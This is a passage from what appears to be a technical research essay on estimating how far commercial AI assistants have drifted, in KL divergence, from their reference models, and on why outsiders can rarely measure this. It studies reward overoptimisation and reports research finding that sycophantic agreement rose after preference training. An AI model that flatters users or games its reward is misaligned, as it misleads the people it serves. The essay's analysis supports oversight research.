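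Working one token at a time is easier. The outsider supplies the prompt and the beginning of an answer, then repeatedly samples the next token until the frequencies stabilise. Radvand and colleagues use repeated sampling in a statistical test of whether a particular model wrote a text. With 1,000 samples, the test performed nearly as well as with exact probabilities in most settings, though some may need more. This is a good result for attribution, which only requires separating one source from another, but a KL estimate adds up the errors from every position.

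The cost is also high. At 1,000 samples per position, a 200-token answer takes 200,000 calls, each containing the prompt and all of the answer so far. With a 100-token prompt, that is about 40 million input tokens. At the $10 per million listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, one answer costs $400 before any charge for output, and a usable estimate averages over many answers. The provider must also let callers supply the start of an answer, and some limits make short calls wasteful. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. The method would fail on Astra because the model generates new reasoning on every call before it writes a visible token.

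Rare tokens cause a further problem. A token with a probability of 0.0001 has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws. Its estimated probability is then zero, and a single such token makes the estimated logprob of the whole answer minus infinity. Replacing the zero count with a small number, such as one half, makes the token's logprob 1.6 nats too high.

The outsider could avoid the zeros by computing the entropy of the observed frequencies at each position. This estimate is too low on average, by roughly (S − 1)/(2m) nats, where S is the number of tokens that could occur at that position and m is the number of draws. With 1,000 draws per position, the error over 200 positions is 1.9 nats if 20 tokens are possible at each position, and 9.9 nats if 100 are. The divergence estimate is too high by the same amount. A correction exists, but it depends on S, which includes the tokens that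 never appeared in the draws.

The most promising use of samples is to train a second model to imitate the assistant and read the logprobs from that. The cross-entropy of the assistant's answers under any other model is at least as high as the assistant's entropy, so subtracting the imitator's cross-entropy from the reference policy's gives a lower bound on the divergence. If the imitator's cross-entropy in the example were 0.53 nats per token, the outsider would know the divergence was at least 110 − 106 = 4 nats. The true value is 10, and the outsider could not tell from the samples how loose the bound was. To get within 1 nat of the true value, the imitator's cross-entropy would have to be within 0.005 nats per token of the assistant's entropy.

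### Which distribution users receive

An assistant's answers depend on its weights and on other settings, such as the system prompt, so even a complete set of logprobs would describe only one configuration. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI and one of its staff blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

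The model behind a name can change too. OpenAI offers developers the name "chat-latest", which points to a recent ChatGPT model. The company released or updated the version behind it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, so a study that ran from May to August could have pooled answers from several models. Chauvin and colleagues used logprobs to watch for changes and detected many unannounced ones at other providers.

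Pooling matters because a mixture of models can be closer to the reference than any model in it. Suppose a service sends half its requests to a model that answers A with probability 0.9 and half to one that answers A with probability 0.1. Each model has a KL divergence of 0.368 nats from a reference that gives A a probability of 0.5. Users see A half the time, so the mixture's divergence is zero.

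Many services also cut off improbable tokens before sampling. Under top-p sampling, the model chooses only among the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. Anthropic sets the threshold at 0.99, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any other value. Cutting off at most 1% of the probability adds at most about 0.01 nats per token to the KL divergence, but over 300 tokens this can reach about 3 nats even if the weights are identical. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* claimed that OpenAI forces a threshold of 0.98, which would raise the maximum to about 6 nats. Anthropic also mentions a text watermark that may be absent when a request changes the default sampling settings. Watermarks generally alter the choice of tokens, and how much they shift the distribution depends on the scheme.

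Identical requests don't return identical logprobs either. Over two weeks in August 2025, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" and saw the logprobs of its first token fluctuate. They attribute this kind of noise to other requests a server processes at the same time and to differences between machines. Averaging removes most of it, so it is the least serious of these problems. A lasting software change is harder to deal with. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimising the system that runs it, without changing the weights. Such a change can alter the probabilities slightly, and an outsider couldn't distinguish its effect from that of a small amount of training.

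### Why developers withhold logprobs

The four companies list these restrictions in their documentation without giving reasons, so explaining their motives is partly guesswork. One likely reason is that logprobs leak information. As Chauvin and colleagues note, earlier researchers had used them to recover the text of prompts and to learn proprietary details of a model's internal structure. Another likely reason is that logprobs help rivals imitate an assistant. A competitor who trains a model on the assistant's answers learns which token it chose at each position. With logprobs, the competitor also learns how probable the alternatives were, which makes each answer more useful for training.

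Both concerns seem reasonable, and both apply more strongly to long lists of alternatives than to the logprob of the chosen token. A provider could return only that logprob, roughly as GPT-5.4 did in the users' first tests. Chauvin and colleagues argue that access to logprobs makes an API much more transparent, and they hope users will start to demand it.

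## The missing reference checkpoint

Even if a provider returned the logprob of every token its assistant wrote, including hidden reasoning, an outsider would still need the reference policy to calculate the KL divergence, and might not even know which checkpoint that is.

### Where to put the zero

A commercial assistant passes through many checkpoints before release, and at least three could serve as the reference. One is the base model, which has finished pretraining but has not been trained as an assistant. Another is the model after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which Stiennon et al. and Gao et al. both used. A third is the checkpoint before the latest round of reinforcement learning, if the developer runs several rounds.

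A model's KL divergence depends on which checkpoint is the reference. Given a question, a base model may answer it, add more questions, or continue as if the text came from a web forum. Suppose it writes something in the form of an assistant's reply once in 1,000 tries, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to write only such replies, without changing their relative probabilities. The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is then log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If reinforcement learning moves the model 10 nats away from the fine-tuned model, it ends up 16.9 nats from the base model. The same model might be only 2 nats from the checkpoint before the final round of training.

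By OpenAI's rule of thumb of about 10 nats, this assistant is well short of the turning point, right at it, or far past it, depending on the reference policy, and all three figures are correct. For questions about overoptimisation, the fine-tuned model is the natural reference, because the laboratory curves start there and the 6.9 nats come from learning a format rather than optimising a reward. But this assumes that imitation ends and reward optimisation begins at a definite point, which is hard to identify for OpenAI's early assistants.

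### The text-davinci models

Outsiders came closest to measuring the divergence of a commercial assistant in 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI's API offered code-davinci-002, a base model for code and text, alongside text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which followed instructions. The models were available together for months. OpenAI's *Degraded performance on text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002* (2023), an incident report from February, covers both kinds of model, and its *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) dates from June. OpenAI also published an index for researchers describing how it had trained its models.

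The API even returned logprobs for text that the user supplied. Developers could get these by asking it to repeat the prompt and generate zero new tokens. In *Possible bug?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user did this with text-davinci-003 and the sentence "Is this a bug?" The API returned logprobs for four of the five tokens, because the first has no preceding text. Two identical calls gave totals of −10.256 and −10.252 nats. The 0.004-nat difference worried the user, but it is negligible beside a KL of several nats.

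An outsider could therefore have sampled answers from text-davinci-003, had text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 score them, and estimated the KL divergence from each.

The meaning of these figures would have depended on how the models were related. According to a second-hand account in Linares Pellicer's *GPT is something really wide*, OpenAI fine-tuned code-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-002, then trained that model further with PPO to make text-davinci-003. If so, the KL of text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002 would have measured only the reinforcement-learning stage. According to the index, OpenAI used PPO for text-davinci-003, but at least one reader thought the index didn't specify the starting checkpoint. It also cautioned that models with the same training method might have been trained on different data. So text-davinci-002 was probably the right reference, but outsiders couldn't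 be sure.

It is unclear whether anyone computed the divergence. Under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter proposed systematically comparing davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. But davinci was the wrong base model for this comparison because it was the original GPT-3, while text-davinci-002 came from the later GPT-3.5 series. A KL measured from davinci would therefore have included the difference between two base models. A later commenter argued that experiments on these models would be hard because outsiders couldn't tell what data the models had been trained on, and recommended training new models on known data instead.

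The post corrected its author's mistaken belief that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The author had earlier written about the model's mode collapse, meaning a tendency to concentrate on a few answers, and had blamed RLHF in the title. Many other people shared the belief, and the author had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of them over several months without anyone objecting. The mistake was understandable, because OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT described RLHF, and only a side note to a blog post mentioned that the models in the API used a "similar but slightly different training method".

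The index called this method FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Measuring the KL divergence of text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002 would not have exposed the mistake, because the result does not show which training method produced it. People who believed the model was trained with RLHF would have read the divergence as the result of optimising against a reward model.

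They would have been partly right, since FeedME also selects for human approval. If labellers gave the top rating to one output in ten, and a model learned to write exactly those outputs, its KL divergence from the model that wrote them would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Jan Leike of OpenAI told the post's author that the outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some were trained with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 may have copied the effects of a reward that was never used to train it directly. The KL divergence of text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002 would then leave out some of the optimisation that shaped both.

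### How the opportunity ended

Developers lost access to the necessary logprobs in stages. They used ChatGPT's models through a separate chat interface, which at first returned no logprobs. In *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints*, another forum thread, developers asked for them repeatedly until OpenAI added them. OpenAI had promised them only for tokens the model generates, and one developer who relied on logprobs for supplied text was already considering a move to open models.

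In October 2023, OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for supplied text from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, its newest tuned model outside the chat interface. Willison's *LLM 0.11* had described the model as new that September. According to a forum user, only the base models still offered the feature after the change.

This change limited which models could be the reference more than which could be the policy, because only the reference has to score text that another model wrote. After October, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could still have been the policy in a KL calculation but not the reference, so an outsider working with OpenAI's newest models had to use a base model as the reference.

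OpenAI withdrew the text-davinci models on 4 January 2024, according to an OpenAI email quoted in *PSA*, a forum thread. Some Microsoft cloud customers kept them longer, because existing deployments there could run until 14 June, according to Microsoft's *Legacy models*.

OpenAI still offered a base model after that, but did not identify it as the parent of any assistant. OpenAI's product page *davinci-002* describes the model as a replacement for the GPT-3 base models curie and davinci. (It is not the same model as text-davinci-002.) *GPT-4 API general availability* explained that OpenAI also planned to redirect the old names to the new models. A script that used "davinci" as its reference would therefore have switched to another model on 4 January, with no change to the code.

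OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for shutdown on 28 September 2026. A later version no longer lists them among the models awaiting shutdown, which suggests that they are no longer available.

### Using another model as a stand-in

An outsider without the reference policy could run an open base model in its place. Let p be the policy, q the true reference and s the stand-in. For any answer, log(p/s) equals log(p/q) plus log(q/s). Averaging over the policy's answers gives

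KL(p ‖ s) = KL(p ‖ q) + Σ p(y) log( q(y) / s(y) )

The last term is the error. It can be positive or negative because it is an average over the policy's answers. If it were an average over answers from q, it would be a KL divergence and could never be negative.

In the running two-answer example, the policy gives A a probability of 0.9, the true reference gives it 0.5, and the divergence is 0.368 nats. If the stand-in gives A a probability of 0.8, the error is

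0.9 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.5/0.2) = −0.331

and the outsider gets 0.037 nats, a tenth of the true value. If the stand-in gives A a probability of 0.2, the error is +0.778 and the outsider gets 1.146 nats, about three times the true value. These two stand-ins are equally far from the true reference, with KL(q ‖ s) at 0.223 nats for both. Knowing how closely a stand-in resembles the true reference therefore wouldn't be enough to correct the result, or even to tell whether it was too high or too low.

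Using the same stand-in to compare two assistants doesn't generally cancel the error, because each assistant's error is an average over its own answers. Suppose a second policy has moved only slightly from the true reference and gives A a probability of 0.6. Its true divergence is 0.020 nats, compared with 0.368 for the first policy. Measured from the stand-in, which gives A a probability of 0.8, the second policy's divergence is 0.105 nats and the first's is 0.037, so the ranking is reversed.

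Trying many base models and keeping the lowest divergence doesn't help either. The lowest divergence comes from the model most similar to the assistant, which may not be the one most similar to the assistant's reference policy. In the extreme case, an outsider would find a model identical to the assistant and report a divergence of zero.

With real models, the error could go in either direction. Recent web text contains many answers by AI assistants, so a base model pretrained on it may already favour an assistant's phrasing, which would make the divergence look small. A weak base model may give a very low probability to a strong assistant's solution to a hard problem, which would make the divergence look large even if the assistant's own base model could already solve the problem.

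### Tokenisers and turn markers

A stand-in from another developer will often have a different tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate then fails, because it needs a shared vocabulary. The plain estimate can still compare the total probabilities that the two models give the same text. Suppose the policy writes "unhappy" as a single token with probability 0.2, and the stand-in splits it into "un" and "happy", with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. The stand-in's probability for the word is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the log ratio is log(0.2/0.15), or 0.288.

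This is only approximate, because the stand-in might also be able to build the word from "unh" and "appy". If that route has a probability of 0.01, the word's probability is 0.16 and the log ratio is 0.223. Scoring only the usual split underestimates the word's probability under the stand-in and makes the divergence look too large. The policy may also have several routes to the same text, and ignoring those lowers the estimate. Per-token figures are also ambiguous, since the same answer might have 300 tokens in one model and 360 in the other.

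The format of a conversation causes a different problem, which can arise even with the assistant's true base model. An assistant's prompt contains special markers between turns, and its answer ends with another. A base model may never have seen these markers. If the policy gives the final marker a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.0001, that one token adds log 9,000, or 9.1 nats, to the log ratio. An evaluator could leave the marker out, but the figure would exclude what the assistant has learned about when to stop.

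### How far apart open models are

The two-answer example shows that a stand-in can mislead, but not how much real models differ. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough scale. The researchers took 10,000 texts, averaging 972 bytes, from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They computed each model's log-probability for every text and estimated the KL divergence between two models as half the variance, across texts, of the difference between their log-probabilities.

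They reported the results in bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. One bit is 0.693 nats. For comparison, they estimated the entropy of the texts themselves at about 0.71 bits per byte.

| Pair of models | Median KL (bits per byte) | Mean KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Same small model, pretrained with different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 1.5 |
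| Model and its 8-bit copy | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 | 5.3 |

"Type" here means a family such as Llama or Mistral. The means are well above the medians in most rows because a minority of pairs are extremely far apart.

On this scale, a typical fine-tuned model is closer to its parent than to another model of the same type, so a stand-in can easily add a larger difference than the one the outsider wants to measure. The method treats each KL as a squared distance between two points, which gives a range for the measured KL. If an assistant is 0.40 bits per byte from its true reference and the stand-in is 0.95 from that reference, the distances are the square roots, 0.63 and 0.97. The distance between the assistant and the stand-in must lie between the difference and the sum of these two numbers, so the measured KL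 could be anything from 0.12 to 2.6 bits per byte. If the assistant and the stand-in differed from the reference in unrelated ways, the two directions would be roughly at right angles, and the measured KL would be about 1.35, more than three times the true value. With a stand-in of another type, at 2.2 from the true reference, the range is 0.72 to 4.5, all of it above the true value.

Even an 8-bit copy of the reference model is an unreliable substitute. Making one requires only quantisation, which stores the model's weights with less precision to save memory and involves no further training. Yet Kishino and colleagues found that the median KL between 8-bit copies and their originals was slightly higher than the median for fine-tuning. The comparison is loose because they used 50 popular models for quantisation and 66 pairs of models for fine-tuning. But quantisation shifted models of the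 same type in very similar directions, so measuring over more texts would not average the effect out. An outsider who runs a quantised reference, or whose provider serves a quantised assistant, would measure some divergence even if the two models had identical weights before quantisation.

The row for random seeds is for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, one of a suite of open models that EleutherAI built for research. Its median of 0.12 suggests that even an outsider with a developer's pretraining data and code couldn't recreate the exact base model by repeating the training.

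These differences are much larger than the divergences in the laboratory curves. Ten nats spread over a 300-token answer, or about 1,200 bytes, is 0.012 bits per byte. The median difference between two random models of the same type is about 80 times that.

The factor of 80 is only a rough indication, because the Kyoto figures come from fixed texts rather than the policy's own answers. If training taught an assistant to open every reply with the same flattering phrase, its whole-answer KL could rise by several nats, but the KL measured on texts that never contain the phrase would barely change. Kishino and colleagues checked their choice of texts by drawing another 10,000 from the same collection, and the two sets of KL values correlated at 0.99 across checkpoints of the small Pythia model. They did not test other kinds of text, such as conversations.

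The study's formula is also an approximation that works best for similar models. In the two-answer case, with equal numbers of A and B as the fixed texts, it gives 0.021 nats for a policy at 0.6 and a reference at 0.5, close to the true 0.020. For a policy at 0.9 it gives 0.603 nats, but the true divergence is 0.368. Swapping the two models doesn't change the result, and the formula ignores any difference between them that is the same for every text. The study is therefore good evidence that models from different pretraining runs are far apart, but its figures can't be subtracted from an outsider's measurement to correct it.

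Publishing an assistant's weights would let outsiders compute its logprobs, but if the developer released only the finished model, they would still lack the reference model. Sometimes the base model is public but nobody has recorded which assistants came from it. Kishino and colleagues drew their 66 pairs from 1,018 open models, and they mention incomplete information about base models as one constraint on their choice.

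## Why KL does not add up or compare across training stages

Some developers publish the whole chain of checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases intermediate versions of its Olmo models, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) draws on 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 alone. Anyone with enough computing power can measure how far each stage moved the model. But these measurements can't be added up to give one figure for the finished assistant, and a nat from one kind of training isn't equivalent to a nat from another.

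### Two documented pipelines

Olmo 3 Think is a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The base model went through three training stages to become an assistant, according to Ai2's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025).

It began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, whose reasoning traces came mainly from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The loss contained no reward, but Ai2 selected the examples. For some programming problems, Ai2 sampled up to 16 answers from QwQ-32B and used automatic tests to filter out incorrect ones.

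Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The loss has the same form as the reward-model loss of Stiennon and colleagues, but a log ratio takes the place of the score:

−log σ( β · ℓ(better) − β · ℓ(worse) )

Here ℓ is the log ratio between the policy and the reference for an answer, divided by the answer's length in tokens. The reference is the model at the start of the stage, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. Ai2 treated answers from Qwen3 32B as better and answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as worse. It set β to 5, well above the values near 0.1 that are common elsewhere, but because of the division by length, the effective weight on the whole-answer log ratio is only 0.0005 for a 10,000-token answer.

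The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks, and a language model judged chat answers. Ai2 used no KL penalty at this stage. It had used one with a coefficient of 0.1 for its earlier OLMo 2 32B, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a longer pipeline. After supervised fine-tuning, the model went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for work as an agent, then for general conversation. Z.ai removed the KL penalty to speed up the reinforcement learning. In a final stage, the model learned to imitate its own earlier checkpoints, because training for one goal after another had weakened some of its abilities.

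| Stage | What training maximises | Reference and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think: SFT | Probability of the example answers | None |
| Olmo 3 Think: DPO | Preference for the larger Qwen model's answers | SFT checkpoint, β = 5 per token |
| Olmo 3 Think: RL | Automatic checks and a judge's scores | No penalty |
| GLM-5: SFT | Probability of the example answers | None |
| GLM-5: RL for reasoning, agents and conversation | Outcome checks, rules and reward models | No penalty |
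| GLM-5: final distillation | Agreement with earlier checkpoints | The earlier checkpoints are the target |

Only one of these stages, Olmo's DPO, penalises divergence from a fixed reference in the way that the laboratory studies describe.

Developers of closed assistants disclose much less. They usually publish a system card with each release, but these cards mostly cover test results and tend to describe training in general terms, such as "reinforcement learning from human feedback". A reader normally can't build a table like this one from a system card, because they would need to know the order of the stages, the teachers, the references and the penalties. If a developer did publish a KL figure for its assistant, outsiders would also need to know which stages it covered.

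### Stage-wise figures do not sum

Adding up the KL divergences of separate training stages does not generally give the final model's divergence from the original reference. Suppose the reference in the two-answer example gives A a probability of 0.5, a first stage raises it to 0.9, and a second stage lowers it to 0.6. The stages have KL divergences of 0.368 and 0.311 nats, which sum to 0.679, but the final model's divergence from the original reference is only 0.020 nats.

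Suppose instead that the second stage raises A to 0.99. This stage has a divergence of 0.071 nats, so the sum is 0.439 nats, but the final model's divergence from the starting model is 0.637 nats. The sum is almost a third too low here, whereas it was more than thirty times too high in the previous case.

One identity explains both results. If p₀ is the starting model, p₁ the model after the first stage and p₂ the model after the second, then

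KL(p₂ ‖ p₀) = KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) + KL(p₂ ‖ p₁) + Σ ( p₂(y) − p₁(y) ) log( p₁(y) / p₀(y) )

The same algebra gave the error from a stand-in reference. The last term depends on whether the second stage continues or reverses the changes of the first. In the example, the first stage gives A a log ratio of 0.588 and B a log ratio of −1.609, a difference of 2.197. Moving 0.3 of the probability back from A to B makes the last term −0.3 × 2.197 = −0.659, so the total KL is 0.679 − 0.659 = 0.020. Moving another 0.09 towards A instead makes the last term +0.198, so the total KL is 0.439 + 0.198 = 0.637.

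The KL divergences of the stages add up to the total if the last term is zero, as in the earlier example of a fine-tuned model at 6.9 nats from its base and a finished assistant at 16.9. Fine-tuning had made every assistant-style reply 1,000 times as probable, so all the replies had the same log ratio, and reinforcement learning could redistribute probability among them without changing the average log ratio. Real fine-tuning favours some replies over others, so the term will rarely be zero.

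The correction term can also be much larger for long answers than for the two short answers. If the first stage's log ratios for two kinds of long answer differ by 20 nats, a second stage that moves a tenth of the probability from one kind to the other changes the total by 2 nats. To compute the correction term, an evaluator would need to sample answers from the final model and score them with both earlier checkpoints. An evaluator with that much access could more easily measure the final model's divergence from the starting model directly.

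Some evidence suggests that real training stages partly undo each other. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 69.1 after supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges chat answers. Its score rose to 78.6 after DPO, then fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning. When Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, the score fell back to 69.1, while scores on several mathematics and instruction-following tests rose. A test score isn't a probability distribution, and the final model certainly differs from the fine-tuned one. But the pattern suggests that the correction would be negative for at least some chat prompts. The same is probably true of GLM-5, whose final stage is meant to restore what earlier stages had weakened.

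### Supervised fine-tuning

Learning an assistant's format can add many nats of KL without any reward, as with the fine-tuned model at 6.9 nats from its base. The rarer the format is in the base model's output, the more KL it adds. If a base model would open a reply with a reasoning trace only once in a million tries, learning to do so every time adds 13.8 nats, which is already more than the 10 in OpenAI's rule of thumb.

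Lambert's 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes the loss in supervised fine-tuning as equivalent to a KL divergence with the example data first and the policy second. A model that learned the examples perfectly would have the same distribution as the data, so its divergence from the base model would equal the data's divergence from the base model, however long training took. A developer who chose examples in an unusual style would get a higher divergence than one who chose ordinary prose, even if people liked the two assistants equally.

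Supervised fine-tuning also tends to move a model further than reinforcement learning does for the same gain. A study of forgetting by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which Lambert discusses, found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to arrive at those close to the original model. A ranking by KL from a shared base model could therefore put a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning above one trained only with reinforcement learning, even though the first was never trained on a reward.

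But subtracting the whole stage would also remove some optimisation, because selecting the examples is a form of optimisation, as it was in OpenAI's FeedME. Ai2 filtered some of its examples for correctness, and Z.ai improved its coding and agent examples with reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, which discards answers that fail a check. The divergence from the base model reflects both this selection and the change of format, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

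Reinforcement learning can teach format too. Ai2 trained several versions of Olmo 3, called RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so any change in how these models lay out their answers counts towards the KL divergence of that stage. In Olmo 3 Think, most of that change happened during supervised fine-tuning, so the same KL divergence in the two models' reinforcement-learning stages would reflect different kinds of change.

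A model's behaviour can change a lot during DPO, before the last reference is set. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B showed sycophantic agreement, which is agreeing with users for the sake of it. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. KL measured from the DPO checkpoint, where reinforcement learning began, would not include that increase because it would already be part of the reference.

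The researchers also trained separate models on each of the two main kinds of preference pair. Pairs that simply contrasted a larger model with a smaller one led to more sycophantic agreement than pairs that GPT had judged, so this wasn't straightforward optimisation for approval either. Even a full account of the rewards in a pipeline might therefore not identify the stage that produced an unwanted trait.

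### Distillation

Distillation trains a student to imitate a teacher. When the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, this is supervised fine-tuning with a model as the author of the examples. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself and the teacher scores every token. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, show that this works like reinforcement learning with a reward of

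log p_T(token) − log q(token)

where p_T is the teacher and q is the student. The reward is positive when the teacher thinks the token more probable than the student does. *GLM-5* describes almost exactly this replacement: Z.ai kept its reinforcement-learning loss and put the log ratio where the reward signal had been. A developer could fairly describe such a stage as reinforcement learning or as imitation.

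On-policy distillation is now common in large pipelines. Zhao and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models that use it. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses distillation from several teachers instead of a reinforcement-learning stage that had merged specialised models.

A student model can inherit overoptimisation without any reward optimisation of its own. Suppose A is a flattering but unhelpful answer that a reward model overrates. A teacher initially gives A a probability of 0.5, and training against the reward model raises this to 0.99. A student from another model family starts at 0.3 and learns to copy the teacher exactly. Measured from each model's starting point, the KL is 0.64 nats for the teacher and 1.14 nats for the student. If the developer uses the student as the reference for a new stage,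 its KL at the start of that stage is zero. The three KL values differ even though the teacher and student behave identically and any harm from the reward model is the same.

Distillation can also lower the divergence while preserving the benefit of the teacher's training. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics prompts and trained a teacher on this fixed set for many steps. They then trained a student from the original model. The reward for each token was the log ratio between the teacher's and the original model's probabilities, and a limit on the size of the updates kept the student near its starting point. The results below are for Nanbeige4-3B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics competition problems.

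| Model | Training steps | Score (%) | KL from the original model (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 63.9 | 0 |
| Teacher | 60 | 68.1 | 0.016 |
| Teacher | 120 | 70.2 | 0.023 |
| Student | 16 | 68.3 | 0.009 |
| Student | 20 | 70.2 | 0.017 |
| Student | 32 | 73.3 | 0.026 |

After 20 steps, the student matched the teacher's best score in the table with about a quarter less divergence. After 32 steps, it scored 3.1 points higher, with slightly more divergence than the teacher. In a separate run on Qwen3-4B, a student scored 65.1 when its teacher had scored 61.0, and Chen and colleagues report that the student's KL was low.

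They conclude that much of the teacher's divergence was drift that didn't improve its answers. The table supports this, but the evidence that students can beat their teachers is weaker. The Qwen teacher had trained under a fairly strict constraint. With a looser one, it scored 67.6, and its student only matched it, again at lower KL. The researchers also used this competition to choose between models, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

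Producing the student required 120 steps of reward optimisation on the teacher, followed by further training of the student itself. The combined process involved more optimisation than the teacher's training alone but ended closer to the original model, which is a problem for anyone using KL to measure optimisation strength.

These figures are also tiny only because they are measured per token. The original model's answers averaged about 25,000 tokens on a similar competition. At that length, 0.023 and 0.017 nats per token would add up to about 575 and 425 nats per answer.

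Chen and colleagues also repeated the procedure over several batches on Qwen3-4B. The student from the second batch was 0.026 nats per token from the original model and averaged 73.6 on three competitions. A model trained on two batches without distillation was 0.030 nats per token from the original and averaged 68.4, down from 70.6 after one batch. An outsider with only the two KL figures would think the models had been optimised about equally.

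How a model is distilled also affects later training stages. Zhao and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B into a 0.6-billion-parameter student in several ways, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. When the student was distilled on its own answers, with the divergence from student to teacher as the loss, it started reinforcement learning at about 45% on a mathematics test and fell to about 36%. When the arguments of the divergence were swapped, it started at about 40% and rose to about 45%. A KL figure for the reinforcement-learning stage would therefore need to come with a description of the distillation before it.

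GLM-5's final stage raises a further problem because the student learned from several teachers, each an earlier checkpoint. Z.ai took prompts from the different teachers' training sets, so the teacher varied by prompt. If an evaluator chose a single checkpoint as the reference, the measured KL would average recovery of old behaviour on some prompts with new changes on others.

### Merged checkpoints

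Developers can also change a model without training it, by averaging the weights of different checkpoints. *Olmo 3* documents several cases in which Ai2 did this. The supervised checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think 32B is a weighted average of two models that Ai2 trained at different learning rates. DPO then started from this average, so its reference was a model that no single training run had produced.

Averaging can improve a model. In an earlier phase of the 32B model's training, two separate runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a set of mathematics tests, and the model made by averaging them scored 69.7. Averaging involved no additional optimisation, but it changed the model's distribution and its divergence from any earlier checkpoint.

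The divergence of a merged model doesn't follow from the divergences of its parts. Suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs A with probability σ(w). The reference has w = 0 and a probability of 0.5. A trained version has w = 2.197 and a probability of 0.9, at a divergence of 0.368 nats. Averaging the two weights gives a probability of 0.75 and a divergence of 0.131 nats, while the average of the two divergences, 0 and 0.368, is 0.184. For a network with billions of weights, no simple formula gives the merged model's divergence, so the developer has to measure it.

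### Moving references

KL was once a setting that developers chose in advance. Lambert describes how the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models picked a target KL, then raised the penalty during training when KL was above the target and lowered it when KL was below. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at about the same KL, which made them easier to compare. The comparison worked because every run had the same starting model, reward and kind of training.

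Some developers reset the reference to a recent checkpoint during long training runs, because a fixed reference can stop being useful and still hold the policy back. Suppose a run raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 and resets the reference each time the probability has risen by 0.1. The logged KL just before each reset would be 0.020, 0.022, 0.026 and 0.037 nats. The largest is a tenth of the KL from the starting policy, which is 0.368 nats, and all four sum to only 0.104.

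More frequent resets make the logged KL even smaller. With a reset after every change of 0.01, no entry would exceed 0.001 nats, and the sum would be about 0.011. Because KL grows with the square of a small change, halving the size of each step roughly halves the sum.

Some training methods effectively reset the reference at every update. Chen and colleagues describe trust-region methods, which try to keep training stable by limiting the divergence between a policy and the version immediately before it. A log may record this quantity as "KL", but it measures how much the policy changes at each update and gives little indication of how much it has changed in total.

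The reference can even change along with the policy. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained a student to work as an agent without hints, using a teacher that could see hints about how a stronger model had done the task. The student and teacher shared the same weights and differed only in whether they saw the hints, so training the student also changed the teacher. In one version of the method, the reward penalised the student's divergence from the teacher. The researchers dropped the usual penalty on divergence from the base model, citing evidence that it can hurt performance.

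In this set-up, the penalty measures how much the hints change the model's answers, so the logged divergence falls as the student learns. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.5 without a hint and 0.9 with one. The student's divergence from the teacher is then 0.511 nats. If training raises the probability without a hint to 0.9 and leaves the other unchanged, the divergence falls to zero, even though the student has moved 0.368 nats from where it began.

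### Runs without a penalty

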